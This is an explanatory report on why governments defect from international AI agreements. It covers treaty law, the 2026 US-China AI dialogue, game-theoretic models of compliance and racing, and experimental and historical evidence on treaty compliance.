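# State defection from international AI agreements: why parties comply only while it serves their interests

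## What state defection is and why no authority prevents it

An international AI agreement is a promise between governments about what each will or won't do with the technology. Governments might agree to cap the computing power used to train a single model, to report dangerous accidents to one another, to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, or to halt work on more capable systems for some years. State defection is a government's decision to stop keeping such an agreement. No court or police force can hold the United States or China to its word, so an agreement between them lasts only while each expects to do better by keeping it than by cheating or leaving.

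The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out how states make, keep and end treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. Governments also make political commitments, in joint statements and parallel press releases, that neither side intends to be legally binding. A state can defect from either, and the legal consequences differ, though probably less than one would expect.

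### Forms of defection

People usually think of defection as secret violation. The government stays in the agreement, attends the meetings and files its declarations while a laboratory under its control trains a forbidden model in a data centre unknown to inspectors. In an open breach, the government announces that it will exceed the limit, or expels the inspectors, without using any exit that the text offers. Lawful withdrawal breaks no rules, and arms-control treaties commonly let a party leave after some months' notice. It still counts as defection here because the other parties joined to obtain restraint, and the withdrawing state's restraint ends when the notice runs out.

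Slow erosion of compliance is harder to date. A government ratifies the limits and passes a law to apply them at home. Then it leaves the regulator without engineers, grants exemptions for research with a security purpose, and lets the cases against its largest developers lapse. No minister decides to leave the agreement, and for a long time the other parties see what looks like ordinary administrative weakness, which some of it may be. A workable rule is that the state is violating the agreement, usually in secret, once officials know that their own companies are exceeding the limit and choose to let them. Before that point the government lacks the capacity to enforce the limit, and other states would do better to help it than to punish it.

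The same distinction separates a state that defects from a firm that evades a rule its government is trying to enforce. Suppose that foreign intelligence finds an unregistered cluster of AI chips. If a company hid the cluster from its own regulator, the government can respond with search warrants, fines, prison sentences and control of the electricity supply. If the government ordered the cluster or protects it, it can use those same powers to support the violation, and only other governments can object. The two cases look identical in satellite images, but other governments can tell them apart by whether the government, once shown the evidence, raids the site and reports back or denies, delays and refuses access. Drafters can make that response easier to interpret by requiring each party to investigate a credible report within a fixed number of days and show the others what it found.

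Participation, which means joining an agreement and staying in it, is also distinct from compliance, which means obeying its rules. A state can comply fully until the day it lawfully withdraws. A state that never joined cannot violate the agreement, but if it has many advanced chips, it can undo the effect of everyone else's restraint. Strict limits with intrusive inspection give some states a reason to stay out, while softer terms bring them in but make their compliance less valuable. In the extreme case, every state joins and complies because the agreement requires only what they were already doing. A high rate of compliance is therefore weak evidence that an agreement has changed any state's behaviour.

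### What international law provides when a party breaks its word

Treaty law starts from the rule that agreements must be kept (*pacta sunt servanda*), which almost all states accept. The parties to the Convention noted in its preamble that the rule is universally recognized, and Article 26 requires parties to a treaty to perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a state may not use its domestic law to justify failing to perform, so a government is still answerable if its parliament refuses to fund the AI regulator.

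When a party breaks that duty, the others' main remedy is Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, which covers material breach. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". A secret training run above the agreed cap would almost certainly qualify, while late paperwork would not. In a treaty between two states, the injured party may then suspend or end the treaty. In a treaty with more parties, the others can suspend or end it by unanimous agreement, and a party that the breach specially affects can suspend it towards the violator alone. If the breach "radically changes the position of every party", any innocent party may suspend its own obligations towards everyone. Its drafters had disarmament in mind for that last rule, because one state's rearming removes the reason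 for all the others to stay disarmed, and limits on AI development fit the same description.

The remedy amounts to permission to stop complying. If one state breaks a pause on AI development, the others may legally resume development too. This restores equal legal footing but not the restraint the parties negotiated for, and it helps little if the violator has already gained a long lead. The parties can write better remedies into the treaty in advance, because Article 60 gives way to any provision in the treaty that applies to a breach.

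A state may also try to escape a treaty under Article 62, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. The plea succeeds only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state may not rely on a change caused by its own breach. A government might argue that a sudden advance in AI meets these tests, but the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, has been unreceptive to such arguments. In 1997 it rejected Hungary's attempt to leave a dam treaty with Slovakia, holding that new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen and that the plea should succeed only in exceptional cases. An AI agreement would be even harder to escape this way if its text recorded that the parties expected rapid progress.

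A state may withdraw from a treaty as its terms provide, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that there is no right to leave, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state with such an implied right must give twelve months' notice. Omitting a withdrawal clause therefore makes lawful exit harder, but it does not stop a state from leaving unlawfully.

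All these remedies depend on states to carry them out. The injured party has to discover the breach, judge whether it is material and announce what it will do. Under Article 65 it must notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If another party objects, they seek a peaceful settlement. If they have not reached one after a further year, either side may request conciliation, which produces a non-binding report. Neither of the two states that matter most for AI has agreed to conciliation under the Convention. China excluded the article on conciliation when it joined in 1997. The United States signed in 1970 but never ratified, although its government accepts much of the text as customary law.

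There is also no higher body to appeal to. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction. The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto such measures. After the Court ruled against the United States in a case brought by Nicaragua in 1986, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. States may also respond to a breach with proportionate countermeasures outside the treaty, such as withholding a benefit they owe the violator, but a government has to decide that doing so is worth the disadvantages.

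### Self-enforcement

Because no authority stands above the parties, they can enforce an agreement only through their own actions toward each other. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it, given how the others will respond if it defects.

Two colleagues who share the drive to work have an agreement of this sort. They drive on alternate weeks, with no contract and no thought of a lawsuit. Either could save petrol by not turning up one Monday, but the other would notice within minutes and refuse to drive the following week. Each keeps to the arrangement, even if they aren't friends, because a year of shared driving is worth more than one free morning. The arrangement is weaker if one of them is moving to another city on Friday, or if missed turns take months to come to light.

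An agreement on AI would have to work in the same way under worse conditions. A hidden training run may go unnoticed for a long time, and a state with a large enough lead in AI might leave other states unable to respond effectively. Whether the agreement holds depends on what each state gains from cheating once, how soon the others find out, and how much it values keeping the agreement in place.

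States keep most of their treaties most of the time, often without any threat in view. Many international lawyers would say that the account given here is therefore too cynical, because states also comply from habit, from respect for law, or because their own courts and civil servants apply the rules routinely. There is truth in this, and much of it fits the account, since governments benefit from a reputation for keeping promises and from avoiding quarrels with their own courts. It is unclear how much these motives weigh when defecting could bring military or economic dominance, and compliance with low-stakes treaties, such as those on postal rates, offers little guidance.

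A self-enforcing agreement still needs legal text to define what counts as a violation. If governments never defined a training run or an incident, each may honestly believe that the other cheated.

### What the United States and China have agreed

By the end of 2026 the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, had some arrangements with each other but no agreed limits on AI development. In 2024 they had agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks (2026), an American publication on defence and strategy. The newer arrangements date from September 2026, when the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, in New York shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two governments would notify each other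 of AI incidents that affect national security. The two governments had discussed AI before. In its account of the summit that followed, quoted in War on the Rocks, the Chinese government wrote that the two countries could "continue their dialogue on AI".

Both governments announced the result after the visit, in slightly different words. The American list of outcomes, in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), includes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the same item as an "AI Dialogue", with an exchange "in November 2026" and a channel for AI incidents.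 The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The United States and China agreed only to exchange views and set up a means of contact. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) finds it equally unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other. If an American laboratory lost control of a system and Washington kept quiet, Beijing could complain, but it could not point to a commitment that Washington had broken. A state could hardly violate the arrangement except by refusing to talk.

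War on the Rocks classes the September arrangements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They have no enforcement and no verification, meaning no way to gather and judge evidence on whether a party complies. They do not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that rivals take to make their actions easier to interpret and so reduce the risk of an accidental war. The model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and Barack Obama used it in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

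Such measures can survive between enemies because they demand little of either side and neither gains much by dropping them. They are easy to drop for the same reason. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing data on its armed forces under a European transparency agreement. The measures could still help a future, stricter agreement, because if two governments have formed shared expectations about how each will behave, a departure from them can serve as an early warning.

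The November follow-up added statements of intent. On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue would cover methods for testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgement in command. He added that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which cited the state news agency Xinhua.

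Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to an NPR report on KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump had also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", and in September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted by Stan). Both men might accept a bilateral deal, but they would probably be less willing to accept an inspectorate with international staff.

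The most specific commitment of the year is also the least documented. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Judging by the quotations in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, his wording shifted during the interview. He said at one point that the understanding covered "any military decisions" the technology makes, and at another that both sides had agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Only the broader version would cover a drone's choice of a single target. VOA, the American state broadcaster, reported that neither government included the understanding in a written statement after the talks. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*,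 neither had explained how it would work by 28 November.

An unwritten promise falls outside the Vienna Convention's rules. It may still bind in principle, but in practice nobody can tell a violation from a difference of interpretation. Parties also have a reason to break this promise that they do not have with the incident channel. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, and a person who must approve each step slows the decision down. A commander who removed that person would gain speed, and the other side would have no ready way of finding out.

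## Working out whether each state gains more by complying or by defecting

A drafter can start by writing down four payoffs for each state. Each of the two states either complies with the agreement or races ahead in AI, so there are four possible outcomes: both comply, this state cheats alone, both race, or this state complies alone while the other cheats. The numbers should reflect how the government itself values each outcome, including anything it wrongly believes about the technology, because it will act on those beliefs. This table gives one state's payoffs, in arbitrary units per period:

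| | The other state complies | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state complies | 3 | 0 |
| This state races | 5 | 1 |

If both states have these payoffs, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets a higher payoff by racing, whether the other complies (5 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0), so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, includes a case of this sort in which a defence minister is negotiating limits on autonomous weapons with a rival. If both sides keep to the limits, the minister's country has rough parity and a solid position, but it does best by accelerating while the rival holds back.

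If the payoff for cheating alone falls from 5 to 2, perhaps because each government thinks an unrestrained project would probably escape its control, the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each government now does best by complying if the other complies, and still does best by racing if the other races. With these numbers, it wants to comply if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. If the payoff for cheating alone is 2.5, that threshold rises to two thirds.

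The two games differ in whether the government would still want to cheat if it knew for certain that the other side would comply. If it would, the agreement has to make cheating leave it worse off than complying. Otherwise, the agreement mainly has to supply evidence that the other side is complying, and heavy penalties add little. One treaty can contain both games. *GT-HarmBench* classifies races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, which suggests that a duty to share safety methods needs less enforcement than a cap on compute.

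The leader and the follower need separate payoff tables, because a state that expects to win a race will value racing more than one that expects to lose it. A single table for a "typical state" may describe neither.

### Repeated play and the discount factor

Governments choose again every month, so a state that cheats today faces the other's reaction. Suppose each state complies until the other cheats, and then races permanently. Whether this threat deters cheating depends on how much the governments care about the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ. A government with a δ of 0.9 values next month's payoff at 90% of the same payoff now. The factor is lower if ministers expect to lose office soon, or if they think the agreement may lapse anyway.

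With the payoffs in the table, a state that always complies gets 3 every period:

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

A state that cheats gets 5 once and then 1 in every later period:

5 + δ / (1 − δ)

If we multiply both totals by (1 − δ), complying is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so the discount factor δ must be at least 0.5. For other payoffs, the minimum discount factor is the gain from cheating (here 5 − 3) divided by the difference between the payoffs for cheating alone and for mutual racing (here 5 − 1).

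That calculation assumes that the other side notices a violation after one period. If the violation stays hidden for *k* periods, the cheater collects 5 in each of them before the race begins, and complying is better only if δᵏ is at least 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, δᵏ is 0.53 for six periods and 0.48 for seven, so the agreement holds if detection takes six periods but fails if it takes seven.

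A period can be any length, but the discount factor has to change with it. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 per year has a factor of about 0.95 per half-year. If "six periods" means six years in one draft and six months in the next, keeping the factor at 0.9 in both would be a mistake.

The threat to race forever is also rather extreme. After a breach, both states would do better by returning to the agreement, and a potential cheater may count on that. If detection takes one period and the discount factor is 0.9, two periods of racing are enough to cancel the gain from cheating. If detection takes six periods, the other side has to race for 21 to cancel it, and few governments could credibly threaten to race that long.

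### When a successful breakout ends the game

In all these calculations, the victim can still retaliate once it discovers the violation. This is roughly true of trade agreements. A government that secretly subsidises its steel industry wins some export orders, but its partners can impose tariffs as easily as before when they find out, because a year of extra steel sales gives the government no way to stop them.

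A state that achieves a breakout in AI might be able to cheat without facing retaliation. Suppose it cheats for one period and gets 5. With probability *p*, the breakout then succeeds, the other side can no longer respond, and the cheater gets 5 in every later period. Otherwise, the two sides race and the cheater gets 1 per period. At a discount factor of 0.9, compliance is worth 30 in total and cheating is worth 14 + 36*p*, so cheating is worth more when *p* exceeds 16/36, or about 44%.

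Patience helps much less in this case. In the ordinary repeated game, a government that cares more about the future tolerates a longer detection delay, and the tolerable delay grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. Here, a patient government also values permanent dominance highly, so the tolerable chance of a breakout levels off at 50%.

| Discount factor | Longest detection delay the agreement survives, without breakout | Chance of breakout above which cheating pays, with detection after one period |
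|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 period | 17% |
| 0.8 | 3 periods | 38% |
| 0.9 | 6 periods | 44% |
| 0.95 | 13 periods | 47% |

Slow detection makes cheating more attractive in two ways. The cheater receives its payoff of 5 for longer, and it has more time to build the lead that a breakout requires. Even counting only the first effect, with a discount factor of 0.9, a 31% chance of breakout is enough to make cheating the better choice if the violation stays hidden for three periods. If it stays hidden for six, a 6% chance is enough.

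The 44% figure also depends on valuing victory at 5 a period, the same as one period of undetected cheating. If a government values lasting dominance at 10 a period, a 20% chance of victory is enough to make cheating the better choice. The 44% figure further assumes that a complying state is safe from a breakout by the other side. A government that doubts this will value compliance at less than 30.

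### Aarne and Petrie's stability condition

The payoffs so far leave out the possibility that a race ends in disaster for everyone. Aarne and Petrie (2025) include it in a simple model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Their report, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes fitting AI chips with a security processor that could prove to other states what the chips had been doing. In an appendix, they examine when two major powers would keep an agreement built on such chips.

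The model sets the value of mutual compliance at 1 and measures everything else against it. A state can defect by cheating in secret. Once the other side finds out, it drops its own restraint and an unrestricted race follows. Winning the race means gaining a decisive technological advantage without a catastrophe. Losing the race counts as 0, and so does a catastrophe such as loss of control over AI or a war between the racing powers. The agreement is stable if, for each state:

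value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × first defector's chance of winning < 1

The left side is what a defector can expect to get, and the 1 on the right is what it already has. Detection delay affects the last term. The first defector has little better than an even chance of winning if the other side discovers the violation almost at once, but its chance may be far higher if it can build a substantial lead before being discovered.

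In their main example, Aarne and Petrie count keeping the agreement as worth 1 and assume that winning a race is worth at most 1.5 and that a race carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. That risk reduces the value of winning to at most 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, so the agreement holds as long as neither state thinks defecting first would give it more than about a 74% chance of winning (1 / 1.35). They think a chip-based verification system could plausibly detect violations soon enough to keep the chance below that.

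The 10% is based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise the figure to 10% because the respondents allowed for the possibility of international coordination and probably did not count lesser catastrophes caused by competition. The increase seems fair, but the inequality depends on the probability that a government believes when it considers defecting, and a survey of researchers is weak evidence of what governments believe.

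The 1.5 has less behind it and matters more. If a state values territory and resources in proportion to their size, Aarne and Petrie put the value of winning somewhere between 2 and 10. If it mostly wants to keep what it has, the value is close to 1. They chose 1.5 as a balance between the two views. Working out their inequality for other values shows how much depends on that choice:

| Value of winning | Highest tolerable chance of winning, at 5% catastrophe risk | At 10% | At 30% |
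|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% |
| 10 | 11% | 11% | 14% |

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this sensitivity, writing that defection becomes "extremely tempting" once winning is worth 2 or more, though a catastrophe risk of 33% could compensate. At a value of 2 and a risk of 33%, the limit is 75%, close to that of their main example. The lower rows are worse for the agreement. If the limit is below 50%, even immediate detection can't save the agreement, because a defector has about an even chance in a race that both sides start together. At a 10% catastrophe risk, this happens once a state values winning at more than about 2.2. Better inspections would not help with such a state, so the drafter would have to make winning less attractive or the agreement more attractive.

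#### The catastrophe risk that removes the temptation

Even a state that is certain to win the race gains more by complying if the chance of catastrophe is high enough. With the chance of winning set to 1, the inequality requires the value of winning times (1 − chance of catastrophe) to be below 1, so the chance of catastrophe must exceed 1 − 1/(value of winning). This threshold is 33% if winning is worth 1.5, 50% if it is worth 2, and 75% if it is worth 4.

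One text version of Aarne and Petrie's report gives this threshold as 1/(value of winning), which is correct only when the value is 2. For a value of 1.5, it gives a threshold of 67% when a risk of 33% is enough. For values above 2, the error is dangerous because it sets the threshold too low. If winning is worth 4, a drafter using that formula would consider the agreement safe at a catastrophe risk of 30%, but a state with a 90% chance of winning would expect 4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 2.52 from defecting, against 1 from complying.

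Even the correct threshold understates the incentive to defect for a state with a large lead. As Aarne and Petrie point out, a state far enough ahead could give up some of its lead to proceed more carefully, which would lower the chance of catastrophe. A state that values winning at 1.5 and has a 95% chance of winning expects 0.93 from defecting when the risk of catastrophe is 35%, so it complies. If it can use its lead to reduce that risk to 20%, it expects 1.14 and defects.

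#### Whether a leader would join

Aarne and Petrie treat joining as the same choice, but with unequal starting positions. They conclude that, given plausible values, a state with an 80% chance of winning the race might still find it worthwhile to join. Their own baseline does not support this. It values winning at 1.5 and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, so the leader expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing. That is slightly more than the 1 it would get from the agreement, so it stays out. It would join if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%, or if it valued winning at less than about 1.39. Neither is far-fetched, so a weaker form of the claim holds, but a drafter should not assume that a leader this far ahead will sign.

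The shortfall is small enough for the follower to make up. With a 20% chance of winning, the follower expects only 0.27 from a race and has much to lose if the talks fail. Aarne and Petrie suggest that it offer concessions that make the agreement more valuable to the leader. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) likewise predicts that a state's incentives when it enters an agreement will depend sensitively on the gap between the leader and the next state.

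#### Defeat by a rival

Counting defeat as no better than catastrophe makes the agreement look more stable than it is. Aarne and Petrie concede that most states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines. If a government values defeat at 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in the main example falls from 74% to about 68%, because a failed defection is less bad for it. The model also assumes that every violation is total and that discovering one ends the agreement. Real governments would spend a lot of time arguing about a refused inspection or an unexplained data centre.

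### When governments disagree about the danger

The inequality applies to each state separately, using that state's own beliefs. Suppose two governments both value winning at 1.5 and think the first to defect would have a 72% chance of winning. One puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and expects 0.97 from defecting, so it complies. The other puts the risk at 5% and expects 1.03, so it defects. A difference of five percentage points in their risk estimates is enough to break the agreement, because the less worried government defects even if the other complies.

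Stronger disagreement can mean that the two governments face different games. A worried government may rank mutual compliance first and so face a stag hunt, while the other faces the prisoner's dilemma in the opening table. If they choose only once, the unworried government races whatever the other does. The worried one can predict this, so it races too, because racing gives it 1 and complying alone gives it 0. It might prefer to comply alone if it thought a second racer would greatly increase the danger, but then its rival would have even less reason to stop.

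Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) map these possibilities in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed. Two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on the capability gap, the winner's advantage, uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, and how bad each state thinks losing control would be compared with the benefit of a safe victory. If both think losing control would be bad enough, both pause without needing assurance. If neither does, the only stable outcome is a race, which is most likely when the two are nearly level. In between, the states may face a stag hunt, in which each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. The gap can also lead them to choose differently, with a leader confident of winning pausing while the follower races to overtake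 it.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would make a pause more attractive to both sides. Much of their support for this comes from opinion polls and researchers' open letters, which are weak evidence of what a head of government believes in a national security meeting. They accept that the room for a pause currently looks limited.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that the signatories would fear AI development about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. It cites President Kennedy's reported estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. By coincidence, one in three is also the risk at which defection stops being worthwhile in Aarne and Petrie's main example, however good the defector's chances. Two governments that feared an AI race that much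 would find a treaty fairly easy to keep. But each would have to believe that the other was equally afraid, and a government has a strong incentive to exaggerate its fears if that persuades a rival to slow down.

Full agreement about the danger does not always produce restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. The chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of safety research. At low risk, the firms can't sustain a shared slowdown because either one gains by racing. At intermediate risk, both racing and slowing down are stable, as in a stag hunt. At high risk, racing regardless of circumstances is no longer stable. Fudenberg and Koh built the model for companies, but they think the results might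 also apply to competition between the United States and China.

The gain from defecting can be small. In one of their worked examples, a firm with a slight lead earns 0.3396 in discounted profit if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races, so it races. If it expected the rival to slow down as well after catching up, slowing down first would lead to lasting restraint. The firms need a shared expectation about what happens next, which an agreement can provide.

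Hidden progress weakens that expectation. When the firms can conceal new models for a fixed period before releasing them, slowing down at intermediate risk is stable only if that period is below a certain limit. At high enough risk, slowing down can be stable however long the concealment lasts, while at low risk it is not stable for any concealment period. Joint racing is a possible outcome for any length of concealment, so even a treaty between two frightened governments could fail if each expected the other to race.

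Slow monitoring can also hide restraint. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh examine a race between two firms in which stopping is permanent. When monitoring is very noisy, news that one firm has stopped reaches the other too late for it to respond. Racing for ever can then be an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain. Verification in a stag hunt therefore has to prove promptly that a state has stopped, as well as detect one that hasn't.

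### Experiments with known and uncertain thresholds

Governments may agree that a catastrophe is possible and still not know how far they can go before they cause one. The closest experimental evidence comes from climate economics. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett argued that when countries know where a dangerous threshold lies, and avoiding it is well worth the cost, their agreement is self-enforcing, because a country that cheats would bring the catastrophe on everyone, including itself.

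In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the idea on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten and weren't told that the game was about the climate. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, with ten available at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each player lost €15 from a separate reserve of €20. Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding.

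The game had four versions, with ten groups in each. In the first, the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss €15. The second kept the threshold at 150 but made the loss uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. The third fixed the loss but let the threshold fall anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and the fourth made both uncertain. A computerised spinning wheel determined the unknown values after everyone had bought their chips.

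When players know the threshold, cheating is a bad idea. A fair share of 15 chips costs €6. A player who buys none while the other nine buy theirs saves the €6 but loses 75 cents in shared returns and the €15. Eighteen of the 20 groups that knew the threshold avoided the catastrophe, and in each of the two that failed, a single player had contributed far less than promised. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, as all ten groups that faced it succeeded.

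None of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold avoided the catastrophe. In 16 of them it was certain before the wheel turned, and the other four had at most a 20% chance of avoiding it. On average, groups bought 77 chips when only the threshold was uncertain and 80 when both values were, compared with about 151 with no uncertainty. The groups with an uncertain threshold had proposed more, about 166 chips on average compared with 152 with no uncertainty, but most players then bought fewer than they had pledged.

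Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. If everyone is contributing enough to be safe, a player who buys one €1 chip fewer saves 95 cents after the lost return. When the threshold could lie anywhere within a range of 10 chips, the missing chip adds ten percentage points to the chance of losing €15, an expected cost of €1.50. When the range is 20 chips, the expected cost is only 75 cents, so the player gains by cheating. The break-even range is €15 divided by 95 cents, or 15.8 chips, above which the game changes from a coordination game like the stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma.

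The experiment compared five ranges, all centred on 150, with 100 students in each:

| Possible threshold | Groups out of ten certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 version still had at least a 30% chance of escape. Behaviour changed about where the theory predicted, between ranges of 10 and 20. The evidence may be slightly weaker than it looks, because the results for the narrowest and widest ranges match those of the 2012 experiment and are probably the same data.

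Both experiments had a single round, whereas governments can watch each other and adjust. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a ten-round version run in Australia with 240 participants in groups of six. Each participant had $40, and if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold, everyone lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of these received an unexpected warning halfway through that narrowed the range.

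Of the groups that knew from the start that the threshold was $120, 90% gave at least that much, compared with 30% of the groups that never received a warning. A warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds to between $84 and $156 raised the figure only to 40%. One that narrowed it to between $108 and $132 raised it to 70%, although with ten groups in each version, that difference could be due to chance. The narrower warning clearly increased contributions in the later rounds, but only two of those ten groups gave the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety.

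The equivalent threshold for AI would be the capability level at which developers lose control of a system, and no one knows where it lies to within 10%, or even whether a single such level exists. The experiments are discouraging about cooperation under that kind of uncertainty. Cooperation on AI may be even harder, because no player in these games could win a prize by crossing the threshold first. On the other hand, the players were students with a few euros or dollars at stake, and they had no inspectors and no way to punish one another. Two governments could write a precise compute limit into a treaty, but a training run 5% above the limit would not by itself cause a disaster. To make the limit work like a known threshold, the other party would have to respond to even a small violation severely enough to outweigh what the violator gained.

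## What past treaties show about when states comply and when they leave

The payoffs in the previous section were assumptions about how governments choose. Past treaties offer some evidence of whether governments comply only while it suits them, but political scientists have disagreed about how to interpret that evidence since the early 1990s.

### Why Chayes and Chayes expect states to comply

Louis Henkin, an American scholar of international law, claimed that almost all nations keep almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) start from much the same expectation but say no one has shown it to be true. They ask how one would count Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey or Jordan. It isn't obvious whether each year that Iraq didn't invade Jordan should count as an act of compliance.

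The opposite claim, that states break treaties whenever it suits them, is no easier to test. Realists, who explain foreign policy by power and interest, now count a state's reputation and the continued compliance of others among its interests. Chayes and Chayes object that no calculation could then show that a state complied only when it served its interests, except by circular reasoning. The same objection applies to the claim that an AI agreement lasts only while each party expects to do better inside it. Testing that claim requires identifying a state's interests before it decides whether to stay.

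Their reasons for expecting compliance are mostly about how governments work. Officials have little time, so they follow an existing rule unless something prompts them to reconsider it, and anyone who proposes to break a treaty has to persuade many colleagues. The treaty also usually suits the state already. Before the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, about a dozen American departments and White House offices helped settle the country's negotiating position, and each had its own concerns to protect.

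A state also faces worse consequences for an action if it has promised not to take it. The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles. Chayes and Chayes argue that a new Soviet defence system would have drawn a limited American response without the treaty, but that building the same system in breach of it would have damaged relations in every area for a long time.

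Chayes and Chayes think that when states fall short, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the means to do what it promised, or the promised changes take longer than expected. They think states seldom cheat deliberately. They cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of American foreign policy and found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient enough to raise a serious question of whether to keep it.

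The ABM Treaty shows how ambiguity arises and how a government can exploit it. The treaty required each side to place new early-warning radars on the periphery of its territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border. Whether that counted as the periphery was debatable, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Some observers thought that American silence about the earlier radars had encouraged the Soviet Union to build this one. Chayes and Chayes regard Krasnoyarsk as the one alleged Soviet arms-control violation that wasn't open to honest dispute, and the Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989.

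The United States also tested the limits of its commitments. In the 1970s it put opaque shelters over missile silos during construction, although it had promised not to obstruct Soviet monitoring by deliberate concealment. A cap on AI training runs would invite similar behaviour. A laboratory could split one large run into several smaller ones, each under the cap, and its government could wait to see whether anyone complained.

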